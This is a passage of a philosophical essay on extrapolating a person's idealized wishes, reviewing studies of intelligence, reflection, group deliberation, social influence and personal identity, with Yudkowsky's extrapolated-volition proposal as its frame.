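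Edwards and colleagues tried to rule out more of these explanations with a polygenic score for performance on cognitive tests. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Chance determines which of their parents' variants children inherit, so full siblings can have different scores for reasons unrelated to how anyone treated them. The researchers controlled for the parents' scores and used the child's score to estimate the effect of IQ. An increase of one standard deviation in IQ produced by these variants went with views 0.54 standard deviations further to the left.

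This method removes the influence of friends and teachers on the score, but the variants might still affect politics through something other than intelligence, such as personality. The estimate is also probably too high. The researchers calculated that if the true effect were 0.3, their study would have had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, and studies that weak tend to get a clear result only when chance exaggerates the effect. After they also controlled for education and income, the genetic estimates were no longer statistically significant.

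Even if intelligence causes these differences, people may differ in their beliefs about policies rather than in what they want for its own sake. The effect also seems to vary with time and place. Earlier studies found that more intelligent people were, if anything, very slightly more conservative about economics, but in Minnesota they were less conservative. Edwards and colleagues speculate that intelligent people who had moved left over social issues adopted the economic views of their new allies. If so, a more intelligent version of someone might have wanted different things in 1990 and in 2020, even with the same reasoning ability.

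### Making people think more or less

Experiments isolate causes better than comparisons between people, but they change how well people think only slightly and briefly. Some experiments occupy people's attention while they choose. In a 1999 experiment that Dohmen and colleagues describe, people who had to remember a seven-digit number were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack over a healthy one. Dohmen and colleagues also cite a 2005 working paper by Daniel Benjamin, Sebastian Brown and Jesse Shapiro, who found that this kind of mental load made people more impatient and more risk-averse.

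These results agree with the German correlations, but the problem of mistakes arises here too. In *Does Working Memory Load Lead to Greater Impulsivity?* (2006), Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard reanalysed an earlier experiment that seemed to show that load makes people impatient. They argued that load had mostly made participants' choices more random. Even where load does change what people prefer, removing it only restores their usual attention, so it doesn't show what they would choose with twice as much.

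Other researchers have tried to make people more reflective than usual. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had some participants take the Cognitive Reflection Test before they considered moral dilemmas. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to some people for a better overall result.

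In a second experiment, participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, together with a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strength of the argument mattered more when people had time to think about it, as a defender of extrapolation would hope.

The result has not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares the original paper's title, reports two replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think. In the first, with 347 students, neither thinking time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to think. An entry with the same title in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two more failures. In one, taking the reflection test first did not make people's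 answers more utilitarian.

In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, suggest that reflection also affects which acts people regard as moral matters. Their evidence is a correlation between how reflective American adults are and what they moralize, so it can't show that making someone more reflective would change what they moralize.

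Thinking about how a policy works doesn't reliably change people's politics. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain a complicated policy made them realize how little they understood it, which moderated their opinions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, all of which failed.

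These failures remove some of the most direct evidence that a little more thought makes people's moral judgements follow better arguments. They don't show that reflection has no effect, though. Two minutes is very little time to reconsider a lifelong attitude to incest, and the much longer ethics classes described earlier did change some students' opinions.

### Using ability to defend a side

More able people might also use their ability to protect the opinions they already have. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave about 1,100 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. Some participants saw a table about a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 per cent of the users improved,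 compared with 84 per cent of the others. Many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works.

People who were better with numbers did better on this problem. Other participants saw the same kind of table, labeled as comparing crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their answers also depended on their politics, especially among the more numerate. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the figures more carefully when the obvious reading goes against their side.

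Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2020) reported a similar pattern with data about climate change. Connor and colleagues (2020) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and again found that people read the figures in favour of their own side, but more numerate people did not do so more than others. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. So it looks fairly well established that people read figures in their own side's favour, but not that numerical ability makes them do so more.

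The experiment is also hard to interpret. Someone who has good reason to think that handgun bans reduce crime should double-check a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a chemist would double-check a surprising reading. That extra checking would produce the same pattern even if the person had no wish to protect a side. Either explanation is a problem for extrapolation. If a more intelligent Fred checks only the arguments he finds unwelcome, he may become better at defending his starting point without getting closer to what he would want after checking them all.

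### Language models as a distant analogy

Researchers can study how preferences vary with ability by comparing language models that differ greatly in ability, though they can't raise a person's ability tenfold. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life. The more capable models gave more consistent answers. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single scale of values predicted their choices better. Capable models also tended to state similar preferences.

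This may not mean that greater ability makes preferences coherent and brings different minds into agreement. A weak model that often misreads the question will also seem to have inconsistent preferences, for the same reason that Beth seemed to have a different attitude to risk from Ann. The method may also create preferences by forcing a choice, since a model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't answer that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values models expressed were unstable when the same questions were asked in a different format.

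Training makes the comparison even harder to interpret. A more capable model has usually learned from more text, and its developers have often given it more training in how to answer people. Different developers also use similar methods and much of the same text, which could make their models' answers alike whether or not greater ability does. Comparing models of different sizes with identical training would be fairer, but a larger model absorbs more from the same text, so greater ability would still come with more information. The analogy with people is weak in any case, because a model's stated choices may not reflect real preferences.

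### From modest gains to large ones

The studies suggest that a modest gain in ability would change a person only modestly. They would probably make fewer careless mistakes and might be a little more patient. Their politics might move slightly, in a direction that depends partly on where and when they live. If the 0.26 found among siblings were entirely an effect of intelligence, 15 more IQ points would move a person from the middle of the political scale to about the 60th percentile. That change would be noticeable, but most people's main commitments would still be recognizable.

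Even this assumes that making an adult more intelligent would have the same effect as being more intelligent since childhood. The more intelligent sibling in Minnesota had a lifetime of different lessons, jobs and conversations before answering the questions about politics. An adult who became more intelligent last week would have had none of these, and would still have the habits and friendships formed before the change.

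The effects of larger gains in intelligence can't be predicted by extending these trends. In the German study, people who scored one standard deviation higher in ability valued the lottery at about 12 euros more, and the median valuation was 80 euros. If that trend continued for ten standard deviations, people would refuse a certain 190 euros in favour of a lottery that pays 150 on average. That would be a strange result of greater intelligence, and Dohmen and colleagues saw signs in their raw data that the link with risk weakens among people with above-average ability. The link may level off or even reverse beyond the range of human scores, where there is nobody to test.

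These studies also differ in kind from Fred's case, because all the participants used human concepts to answer questions that human researchers had thought of. A much more intelligent Fred might still choose between medicine and the monastery, or he might think of a life that none of the researchers could have imagined.

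## How other people change what a person comes to want

A more intelligent Fred would still think either alone or with other people, and thinking faster could isolate him. If he thought a thousand times faster than everyone around him, one of their days would feel to him like almost three years. Yudkowsky's formula guards against this isolation because it is based on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

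Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the clause. People predictably spend their lives dealing with other people, so a forecast that ignores these interactions is inaccurate. He also thinks some of the ideas and habits people pass to one another make them nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to include these. The two reasons can conflict. Yudkowsky says the process might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, and he doesn't want it to look for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But a forecast aimed only at accuracy would have to include the show if Fred was going to watch it.

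The case for including other people in an extrapolation is clearest with infants. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, and that this direction comes from the baby's genes and parents. If an AI extrapolated the baby's wishes without the parents, the result might be a very powerful mind that was still an infant's and had no wish to be anything else. Yudkowsky thinks this would take respect for the individual much too far, though he admits that a later civilization might disagree. Fred, unlike a baby, has opinions about what sort of person to become, but he got many of them from other people and would normally keep revising them with other people's help.

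### Extrapolating people together or apart

The AI could instead extrapolate each person's preferences separately, then have the extrapolated versions of those people negotiate. Nick Tarleton raised this option in a 2010 paper that presented Yudkowsky's proposal as an approach to machine ethics. The negotiation resembles the parliament of Fred's possible selves, except that the members are different people. This option is attractive because nobody can talk Fred out of his wishes before the AI has worked out what they are.

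The two methods can give Fred different wishes even if he knows the same facts and arguments in both. Suppose he and his sister Nina inherit $100,000 together and have to agree on how much to give to charity. Extrapolated alone, Fred would want to give $20,000 and Nina $80,000. They compromise on $50,000, but Fred still wants to give $20,000 and accepts the other $30,000 only to reach an agreement.

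Now suppose the AI models them growing older together. Fred admires Nina, so each year he moves 40 per cent of the way towards the amount she wants to give, while she moves 10 per cent of the way towards his. After one year Fred wants to give $44,000 and Nina $74,000. After two years the figures are $56,000 and $71,000, and they eventually settle on $68,000. If Fred instead grows older with his friend Max, who starts out wanting to give nothing, the same rule eventually leaves Fred wanting to give only $4,000.

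| Companion | Method | What Fred wants to give | What the two agree to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Apart, then negotiation | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Nina | Together | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Max | Apart, then negotiation | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Max | Together | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Agreement is more complete in the model than among real companions, who rarely agree completely. But unlike negotiation, which only changes what Fred settles for, company changes what he wants. The difference would show if he later had money of his own and could give away as much as he liked.

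Someone who prefers separate extrapolation could say that the extra $48,000 reflects Nina's influence rather than Fred's own wishes. One could reply that Fred's admiration for Nina is part of Fred, and that a model of him that his sister can't influence is a bad model. But this reply is less convincing because it supports including Max equally well. Anyone who wants to include Nina and leave out Max because she makes Fred a better person is assuming that it is better to give more. Separate extrapolation doesn't entirely remove Nina's influence either, since the Fred who wants to give $20,000 has already spent decades as her brother.

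In 2004, Yudkowsky considered why an AI shouldn't simply give each person their own extrapolated wish. He thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. People extrapolated as a group could later choose that arrangement, but people extrapolated separately couldn't change the rules for how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. This argument is about who should control the AI, and it doesn't settle how to find out what Fred wants. An AI could extrapolate Fred among other people and still apply the result only to Fred's own life.

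He also said that he used to favour ruling out even the smallest effect that one person has on another without consent, but came to think that this would remove much of human nature. Fred never agreed to let Nina's example influence him, and few people agree in advance to be changed by their friends.

### Separating discussion from information

In the model, Fred has all the facts before he meets anyone, but in real conversations people also learn facts from each other. Researchers who study public deliberation have tried to separate the effect of learning facts from the effect of being with other people.

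In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Australia. Twelve people from far north Queensland spent four days considering what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through coastal rainforest. They visited the road and heard from witnesses before beginning formal discussions. Goodin and Niemeyer measured the jurors' opinions at the start, after this information phase and at the end, and found that most of the change came in the information phase.

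This suggests that facts and private thought caused most of the change in the jurors' opinions. But this was only one small jury, and the jurors were not alone during the first phase. They could chat between sessions and hear each other's questions, and they knew they would soon have to defend their opinions to the group, which may have made them think harder. People who reflect in private also often imagine what somebody else would say, though they have to supply both sides of the argument themselves.

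A better test comes from a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organizers invite a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. The participants answer the same survey before and after. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin, Donald Green and colleagues, describes a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport, which people had been arguing about for some time, and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue, which few had thought about. Half discussed the airport first and half revenue sharing, and everyone answered questions at the halfway point.

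At that point both halves had come to the same event expecting to discuss both topics, but each had discussed only one. Comparing them therefore removes most of the effect of reading the materials at home and of knowing that a discussion was coming. The discussions changed opinions about revenue sharing much more than opinions about the airport. People who lived near the airport had presumably already heard most of what their neighbours thought about it. If that is the reason, adding company to an extrapolation should matter most for questions the person has never talked over with anyone, and Fred would face many of those. The comparison still doesn't completely isolate the effect of company, because the sessions also gave participants information.

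A much bigger poll, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but did not attend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn, 2021) reports that participants moved towards the other party on many of the issues that divided them most. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to come legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving government bonds to every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Participants also felt warmer towards people in the other party afterwards.

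The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused these changes. But its members had neither the briefings nor the company of other participants, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered. A Democrat could have learned the cost of the bonds from a leaflet. The warmer feelings are harder to explain without the time spent together that weekend, since most of these voters already had plenty of information about the other party.

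### Good company and bad company

Groups can also push people away from what they would think after careful reflection. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, compares people's opinions with their "full-consideration attitudes", the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which are similar to extrapolated wishes. The paper examines three ways discussion might lead people away from these attitudes: by making everyone in a group think alike, by moving the whole group towards an extreme, or by drawing it towards the opinions of its richer, better-educated or male members. None of these happened routinely or strongly in the 21 Deliberative Polls studied, which provided 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue.

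In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and members of the same group came to agree more with each other. Their private answers shifted too, so they were not just being polite to the group.

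The Deliberative Polls mixed people with different opinions, supplied balanced materials and used trained moderators. The Colorado groups were made up of people who largely agreed, and they had no such help. Because the groups differed in several ways, nobody can say which difference mattered most. Psychologists have two common explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. One is that members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. The other is that they want to be seen as good members of the group, or feel surer of themselves when others agree.

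Full information would deal with the first cause, because if Fred already knew every argument, he could not hear a one-sided selection of new ones. It would do much less about the second, because Fred could know every argument on both sides of a question and still be bolder among friends who agreed with him.

### Years of company

All these discussions lasted a few days at most, but Yudkowsky's clause is about growing up. Gautam Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, studied something closer to growing up. In 2007, Delhi's government began requiring many private schools to offer places to poor children, so some wealthy pupils had poor classmates for years while others at similar schools, or in older classes at the same school, did not.

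Rao found that wealthy pupils with poor classmates were more likely to volunteer for charity and shared more money in games where they could keep it all. They were also less likely to discriminate. In an experiment where pupils chose partners for a relay race, they were more willing to pick a fast runner from a poor family over a slower one from a wealthy family. They were also more willing to play with poor children.

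To test whether personal contact was responsible, Rao looked at schools that assigned pupils to study groups by the alphabetical order of their first names. A wealthy child was more likely to work with a poor child if their names were close in the alphabet. These chance pairings also made wealthy pupils more generous, which suggests that contact with poor children mattered, and not just something the schools taught about poverty. The effects on the wealthy pupils' test scores were mixed and fairly small.

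Some of this change could still come from new information. A wealthy child who thinks that poor children are unfriendly may learn otherwise by sitting next to one, much as Fred learns that the diamond is in box B. That would explain the choice of running partner. But the pupils also became more generous towards other wealthy children, about whom they had presumably learned nothing new. They seem to have come to care more about fairness in general.

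Suppose Fred is a wealthy child who left one of these schools just before the rule changed. An AI could extrapolate what he would want among the classmates he had, or among those he would have had a few years later. The second version of Fred would probably be more generous. Most people would call that an improvement, and so would Yudkowsky, since he hoped to include this kind of social influence. But neither version has made a factual mistake that the other could point out.

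### Company through a machine

An AI might also relay people's views to each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system simulated an election using these predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

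Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues also report that the revised statements gave real weight to criticisms made by the minority.

The members never spoke to each other, so nobody could win by being louder, richer or better liked. Their opinions still converged somewhat, which suggests that a written summary can convey part of the influence people have on each other's opinions. It would not convey Fred's admiration for Nina or whatever happened between the children in Delhi. The system also has no way of checking facts, so a group could converge on something false. Because the drafts compete for everyone's approval, a member who approves of the winning draft may have changed their mind or may only have found the wording inoffensive.

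People don't necessarily want an AI to help run their discussions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described public discussions to 1,850 Germans, telling some that an AI would help run them and others that humans would. Those told about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. They were reacting to a description, and might feel differently after trying it. But Yudkowsky's formula says to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, and an AI that modelled these Germans growing wiser through discussions it helped run would be ignoring the reluctance many of them expressed.

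An AI mediator differs from the persuasive models described earlier, which argued for one side. But the difference is partly in the instructions, and a mediator that decides which of Nina's reasons Fred reads has considerable power over him.

### A person from another century

Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to consider what someone whose companions all lived long ago might tell a superintelligence to do. One answer it considers is that they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Asking the AI to predict what people would think a thousand years later would not have solved the problem. The AI would itself change those thousand years, and without it people might have tampered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. Arbital therefore proposes looking for changes that count as progress in any century, such as those from learning facts, considering more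 arguments or understanding oneself better. A change that came only from living among different people would not obviously qualify.

An Athenian slave owner might have approved of slavery partly because he believed that some people were fit only to be ruled. Facts could have corrected that belief, and arguments against slavery already existed in his time. Aristotle defended slavery in the *Politics*, but he also reported that some people thought it contrary to nature and based on force. The Athenian lacked company in which this opinion carried weight, because slaves, who had the most reason to hold it, never took part in the discussion as his equals.

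If the Athenian's preferences were extrapolated in the company of other slave owners, he might become more confident in his views, like the groups in Colorado. If his company were instead the people he owns, once they were free and knew as much as he did, he might change as the pupils in Delhi did. This is a guess, since he would have to change much more than those children did over a few years at school. His admiration for death in battle is a harder case, because it needn't rest on any false belief. He might come to admire only deaths that saved a just city, and still find most modern lives timid.

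An Athenian baby adopted by a modern family would surely grow up with modern values, but that only shows the family's influence, since a modern baby adopted in Athens would presumably have grown up to admire death in battle.

People also tend to expect that anyone who thought long enough in good company would come to agree with them. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligence and worry about making mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheist in the same position to do, and decide that he should extrapolate a wiser version of himself who had grown up further with the rest of humanity. They would want the extrapolation to include the whole world and run long enough for everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky accepts the same procedure but doesn't expect that result. Both sides can endorse the procedure partly because each hopes it will prove them right,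 so our confidence that the Athenian would end up agreeing with us is weak evidence that he would.

The extrapolated Athenian might not stop at our values. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might look back on sending children to school, or on buying mass-produced tools, as we look back on slavery. So if an AI reported that the Athenian would hold the typical opinions of an educated person in 2026, the most likely explanation would be that someone had put educated people from 2026 in the model with him.

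### Who chooses the company

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a similar problem for AIs meant to follow the combined views of many people. He argues that designers have to decide at the start whose views to include, which he calls the question of standing, and can't leave it for the AI to figure out. A group can vote to admit new members, but only existing members get to vote. For example, women first gained the vote in the United States because men voted to give it to them.

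Baum discusses combining many people's views, but the same thing happens when extrapolating only Fred. One could ask Fred whom he would like to grow up with, in line with Yudkowsky's rule about extrapolating people as they wish. But Fred's answer will depend on the company he has kept. Someone from Boulder might well ask for more people from Boulder. One could ask again after he had spent time with other people, but somebody would have to choose those people first.

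Leaving out bad influences is no simpler. Baum asks whether an AI should ignore the views of violent and antisocial people, and notes that ideas of who counts as mad or dangerous have changed greatly over time. He also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and soon became obscene. Including everyone has risks too. Yudkowsky worried that if only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about being nice, the other four fifths might make sure that fifth grew up selfish as well.

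An AI could work out what Fred would want in several kinds of company and see which wishes he has in all of them. In the table above, he wants to give at least $4,000 whether he grows older with Nina, with Max or with neither, so it seems fairly safe to say that he wants to give something. But the range from $4,000 to $68,000 depends on the choice of Nina and Max as companions. A designer who had chosen Max and three of Max's friends would have reported that Fred doesn't care much about charity.

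## Whether the enhanced person is still the same person

Suppose an AI models what Fred would be like if he learned every relevant fact, became far more intelligent and spent fifty years among people he admires. The modelled Fred would spend the whole inheritance on an observatory, and the actual Fred replies that this man isn't him. He could mean that he wouldn't survive so many changes and the result would be somebody else, or that he would survive but with a character he doesn't recognize. Or he may see no reason to do what such a man wants.

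Each of these complaints can be right when the others are wrong. If Fred gets drunk tonight, he will be the same man with much the same character, but his drunken wish to call his old employer has no authority over him when he is sober. His doctor is a different person with a different character, but he would be wise to follow her advice about his heart. A man who comes home from war harsh and suspicious still owes his old debts, though his wife may feel she married someone else.

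### Memory, intention and survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit builds his account of personal identity from direct links between someone's mental states at different times. Fred has such a link to last summer if he remembers a swim he took then, carries out a plan he made then, or still has a desire or character trait he had then. Parfit calls these links psychological connectedness. Connectedness comes in degrees, and he counts it as strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in nearly everyone's actual life. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If Fred at 80 remembers nothing about being ten and has few of the desires he had then, he is barely connected to the boy, but he is still continuous with him because each day of his life is strongly connected to the next.

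On Parfit's view, a later person is Fred if that person is psychologically continuous with him and nobody else is. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) illustrates the last condition with a case in which scientists copy all your psychological states onto a computer. On this view, a single copy would be you, but if they made two, neither would be, because the copies are two people and can't both be you, and neither has the better claim. Parfit found it absurd that a second copy could turn something as good as ordinary survival into something as bad as death. He concluded that we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which each copy has in full, rather than identity.

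Weir also imagines an operation that replaces half your brain with silicon circuits. Most people feel that the person who wakes up must either be you or not be you. Parfit thought such questions may have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. Someone who believes in indivisible souls can insist that there is an answer, but has no obvious way to find it.

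Parfit's conclusion helps anyone extrapolating Fred's wishes, because a requirement of strict identity would rule the project out. The actual Fred still exists while the AI runs its model of him, and the AI may be running a hundred other Freds for a parliament, so they can't all be him. *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that the important relation between the present Joe and galaxy Joe might be some form of psychological continuity rather than identity. But a long enough chain of small changes could make Fred continuous with almost anyone. Connectedness is a stricter requirement, and galaxy Joe might have hardly any of it with the present Joe.

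Weir directs his argument at people who hope to become posthumans, beings so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human. He argues that these people need their survival to matter more than Parfit's view allows. Someone who only wants to consult an enhanced version of themselves avoids this problem, because they don't have to live on as that version.

### A different character

*Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (DeGrazia, 2005) distinguishes two senses of "identity". Numerical identity is being one and the same individual over time. Narrative identity is a person's conception of themselves, including their central values, the story they tell about their life, and the people and roles they identify with. An adolescent who asks "Who am I?" is worried about her narrative identity, since she already knows which individual she is.

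DeGrazia thinks critics of enhancement often confuse narrative identity with numerical identity. They argue that a technology is highly problematic because it changes someone's identity. The technology does change narrative identity, but only a change in numerical identity can safely be assumed to be highly problematic, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

DeGrazia argues that improving someone's memory or mood leaves them numerically the same person on any leading theory of identity. The organism survives, and so do most of the person's memories, intentions and attitudes. In one of his examples, Chris wants medication to make him more outgoing and less anxious. In another, Darian, an academic, wants genetic changes that would improve her memory and let her sleep two hours less. DeGrazia doesn't think either change would violate an untouchable core of the self, since people already change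 their personalities through psychotherapy and improve their minds by reading.

These are modest changes, though, and Darian would probably want much the same things afterwards. DeGrazia favours the view that a human being is essentially a living organism. On this view, an enhanced Fred with Fred's body is still Fred, but a computer model isn't, however closely it resembles him, because it has no living body.

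DeGrazia sees nothing obviously wrong with changing even a central trait if the person freely consents. *Moral Enhancement* suggests that people have reason to preserve their fundamental traits only if those traits have some positive value. By that standard, Fred has no reason to preserve his hatred of Steve, which he would be better off without. His love of the sea is a harder case, because it may be precious to him now but worthless to his extrapolated self.

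### Growing up a second time

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that very large enhancements carry a serious risk of cutting people off from what they value. Part of his argument concerns memory, as John Danaher explains in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The brain stores an outline of an event and fills it in later using present knowledge and concerns. Danaher gives the example of a 120-kilometre bicycle ride he had just finished and considered an achievement. If he became vastly stronger, he could have a perfect recording of the ride and still not think it worth remembering. *Enhancement and Identity* argues that psychological research on autobiographical memory gives some support to fears like Agar's.

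Keeping one's memories may not be enough to remain the same person either. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* describes his comparison with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep all their memories but take on the aliens' values. If memory alone determined identity, the victims would have survived, but few viewers would want to survive in that way.

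Nick Bostrom, who would like to become posthuman, compares enhancement with growing up. An adult has far greater abilities than an infant and very different desires. If the infant still counts as the same person after growing up, someone who becomes posthuman could too. A standard of identity strict enough to rule that out would also rule out the infant's survival, and nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for a child. Bostrom thinks people are most likely to remain the same person when they gain new abilities gradually, freely choose each step, and keep their old abilities, memories, friendships and many of their basic desires.

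Agar replies that adults have an authority over their lives that children lack, an argument Danaher sets out in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014). Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which someone has the resources to make final plans for their own life. A child's plans lack this authority because the adult the child will become has the final say over them. Someone expecting radical enhancement would be a child again in this sense, and if each enhanced self expected another enhancement, the childhood might never end. Danaher objects that this definition comes close to making adulthood the stage after which no more enhancement is desirable.

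Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, adds that children's future adult selves have authority over them partly because most children want to grow up. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, since the future adult would probably object. But adults who don't expect to become posthuman can reject the authority of an imagined enhanced judge who finds their marriage, or their lifelong love of Jane Austen, worthless.

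This directly challenges extrapolation, in which we consult an enhanced Fred but leave the actual Fred as he is. If Fred never intends to become the enhanced Fred, then by Agar's argument he could ignore the enhanced Fred's enthusiasm for observatories, though he would still be foolish to ignore his opinion about which box holds the diamond.

An older objection is that the original person might not survive the enhancement. Aristotle thought that nobody could wish, for a friend's own sake, that the friend become a god, because the friend would no longer be the man he was. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, points out that if someone wouldn't survive becoming posthuman, he could consent only to die and let a new person use his matter, and the new person would have consented to nothing.

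Walker thinks Fred might well survive. He imagines doctors from Mars who gradually replace a sick man's body parts, and finally his brain cells, with devices that do the same work. Everyone who knows the man considers him the same person throughout. Walker also imagines islanders whose newborn babies turn into adults overnight, already fluent in the local language. It would be odd to tell the islanders that all their babies had died. But a newborn has hardly any wishes for the adult to overrule, so the story doesn't help with a case like Fred's, where both versions have firm opinions that conflict.

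### The Russian and his wife

In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that she made her promise to the young man she loved, and that the older man can't release her from it.

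The two men are the same person under Parfit's account of identity, because an unbroken series of ordinary days connects them. The young man's remark about ceasing to exist is a claim about his character and about whom his wife should obey. Danaher describes a similar conflict over smoking. A non-smoker who knows he would want cigarettes once addicted has good reason to treat his addicted self as an opponent.

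Whether she should keep her promise seems to depend on why the Russian changed his mind. If he has simply grown fond of being rich, she has good reason to refuse him. But if he still has his old ideals and has learned that the document would give the land to a corrupt official, refusing him would defeat those ideals. Fred's friends could also ask why he changed his mind when he begs to leave the monastery. For an enhanced self, this question may have no clear answer, because the present person may not understand the enhanced self's reasons well enough to tell whether they show insight or corruption.

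One could combine the values of several selves rather than choose one self to obey, as Pettigrew proposed for the woman deciding whether to have a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) also describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign but knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew would take a weighted average of the selves' values, which can include those of past selves as well as present and future ones.

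Suppose Fernando now rates the donation at 10 and the gift to his children at 6, while the retired Fernando will rate them at 2 and 9. If both selves have equal weight, the averages are 6 for the donation and 7.5 for the gift, so he shouldn't sign. If the present Fernando has three quarters of the weight, the averages are 8 and 6.75, so he should. The answer changes when the present self's share passes about 64 per cent.

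Somebody therefore has to choose the weights. Parfit thought people could reasonably care less about a future in which they will be less connected to who they are now. Weights could be set the same way, so that an enhanced Fred counted for less the less he had in common with the present Fred. If every year of life had equal weight instead, an enhanced Fred who lived for a thousand years would almost completely outvote the Fred of this year. Past selves need a weight too. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now cares only about physics, and it isn't obvious that her old ambition should count for anything. As with Fred's five ideal selves, averaging also requires that different selves' ratings can be compared. That is doubtful even for the two Fernandos, and more so for Fred and a mind far larger than his.

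People may also prefer their present selves out of bias. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, explains much of the opposition to human enhancement. In one experiment they describe, some students received a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar. When the researchers offered a swap, about 90 per cent kept what they had. If the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap.

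Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. Fred's loyalty to his present values might be an attachment of this kind. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses the view that people should have some preference for the values in their present way of life, even if enhancement promises significant benefits. This seems more plausible for values than for the students' gifts, because part of caring about something is not wanting to stop caring about it. But someone with this preference could still defer to their enhanced self if it had a strong enough case.

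### A hundred small steps

Bostrom and Walker both consider gradual change important, and in Christiano's proposal, each self approves the next. Agar isn't reassured by gradualness alone, because dementia often develops slowly and people still have good reason to resist it.

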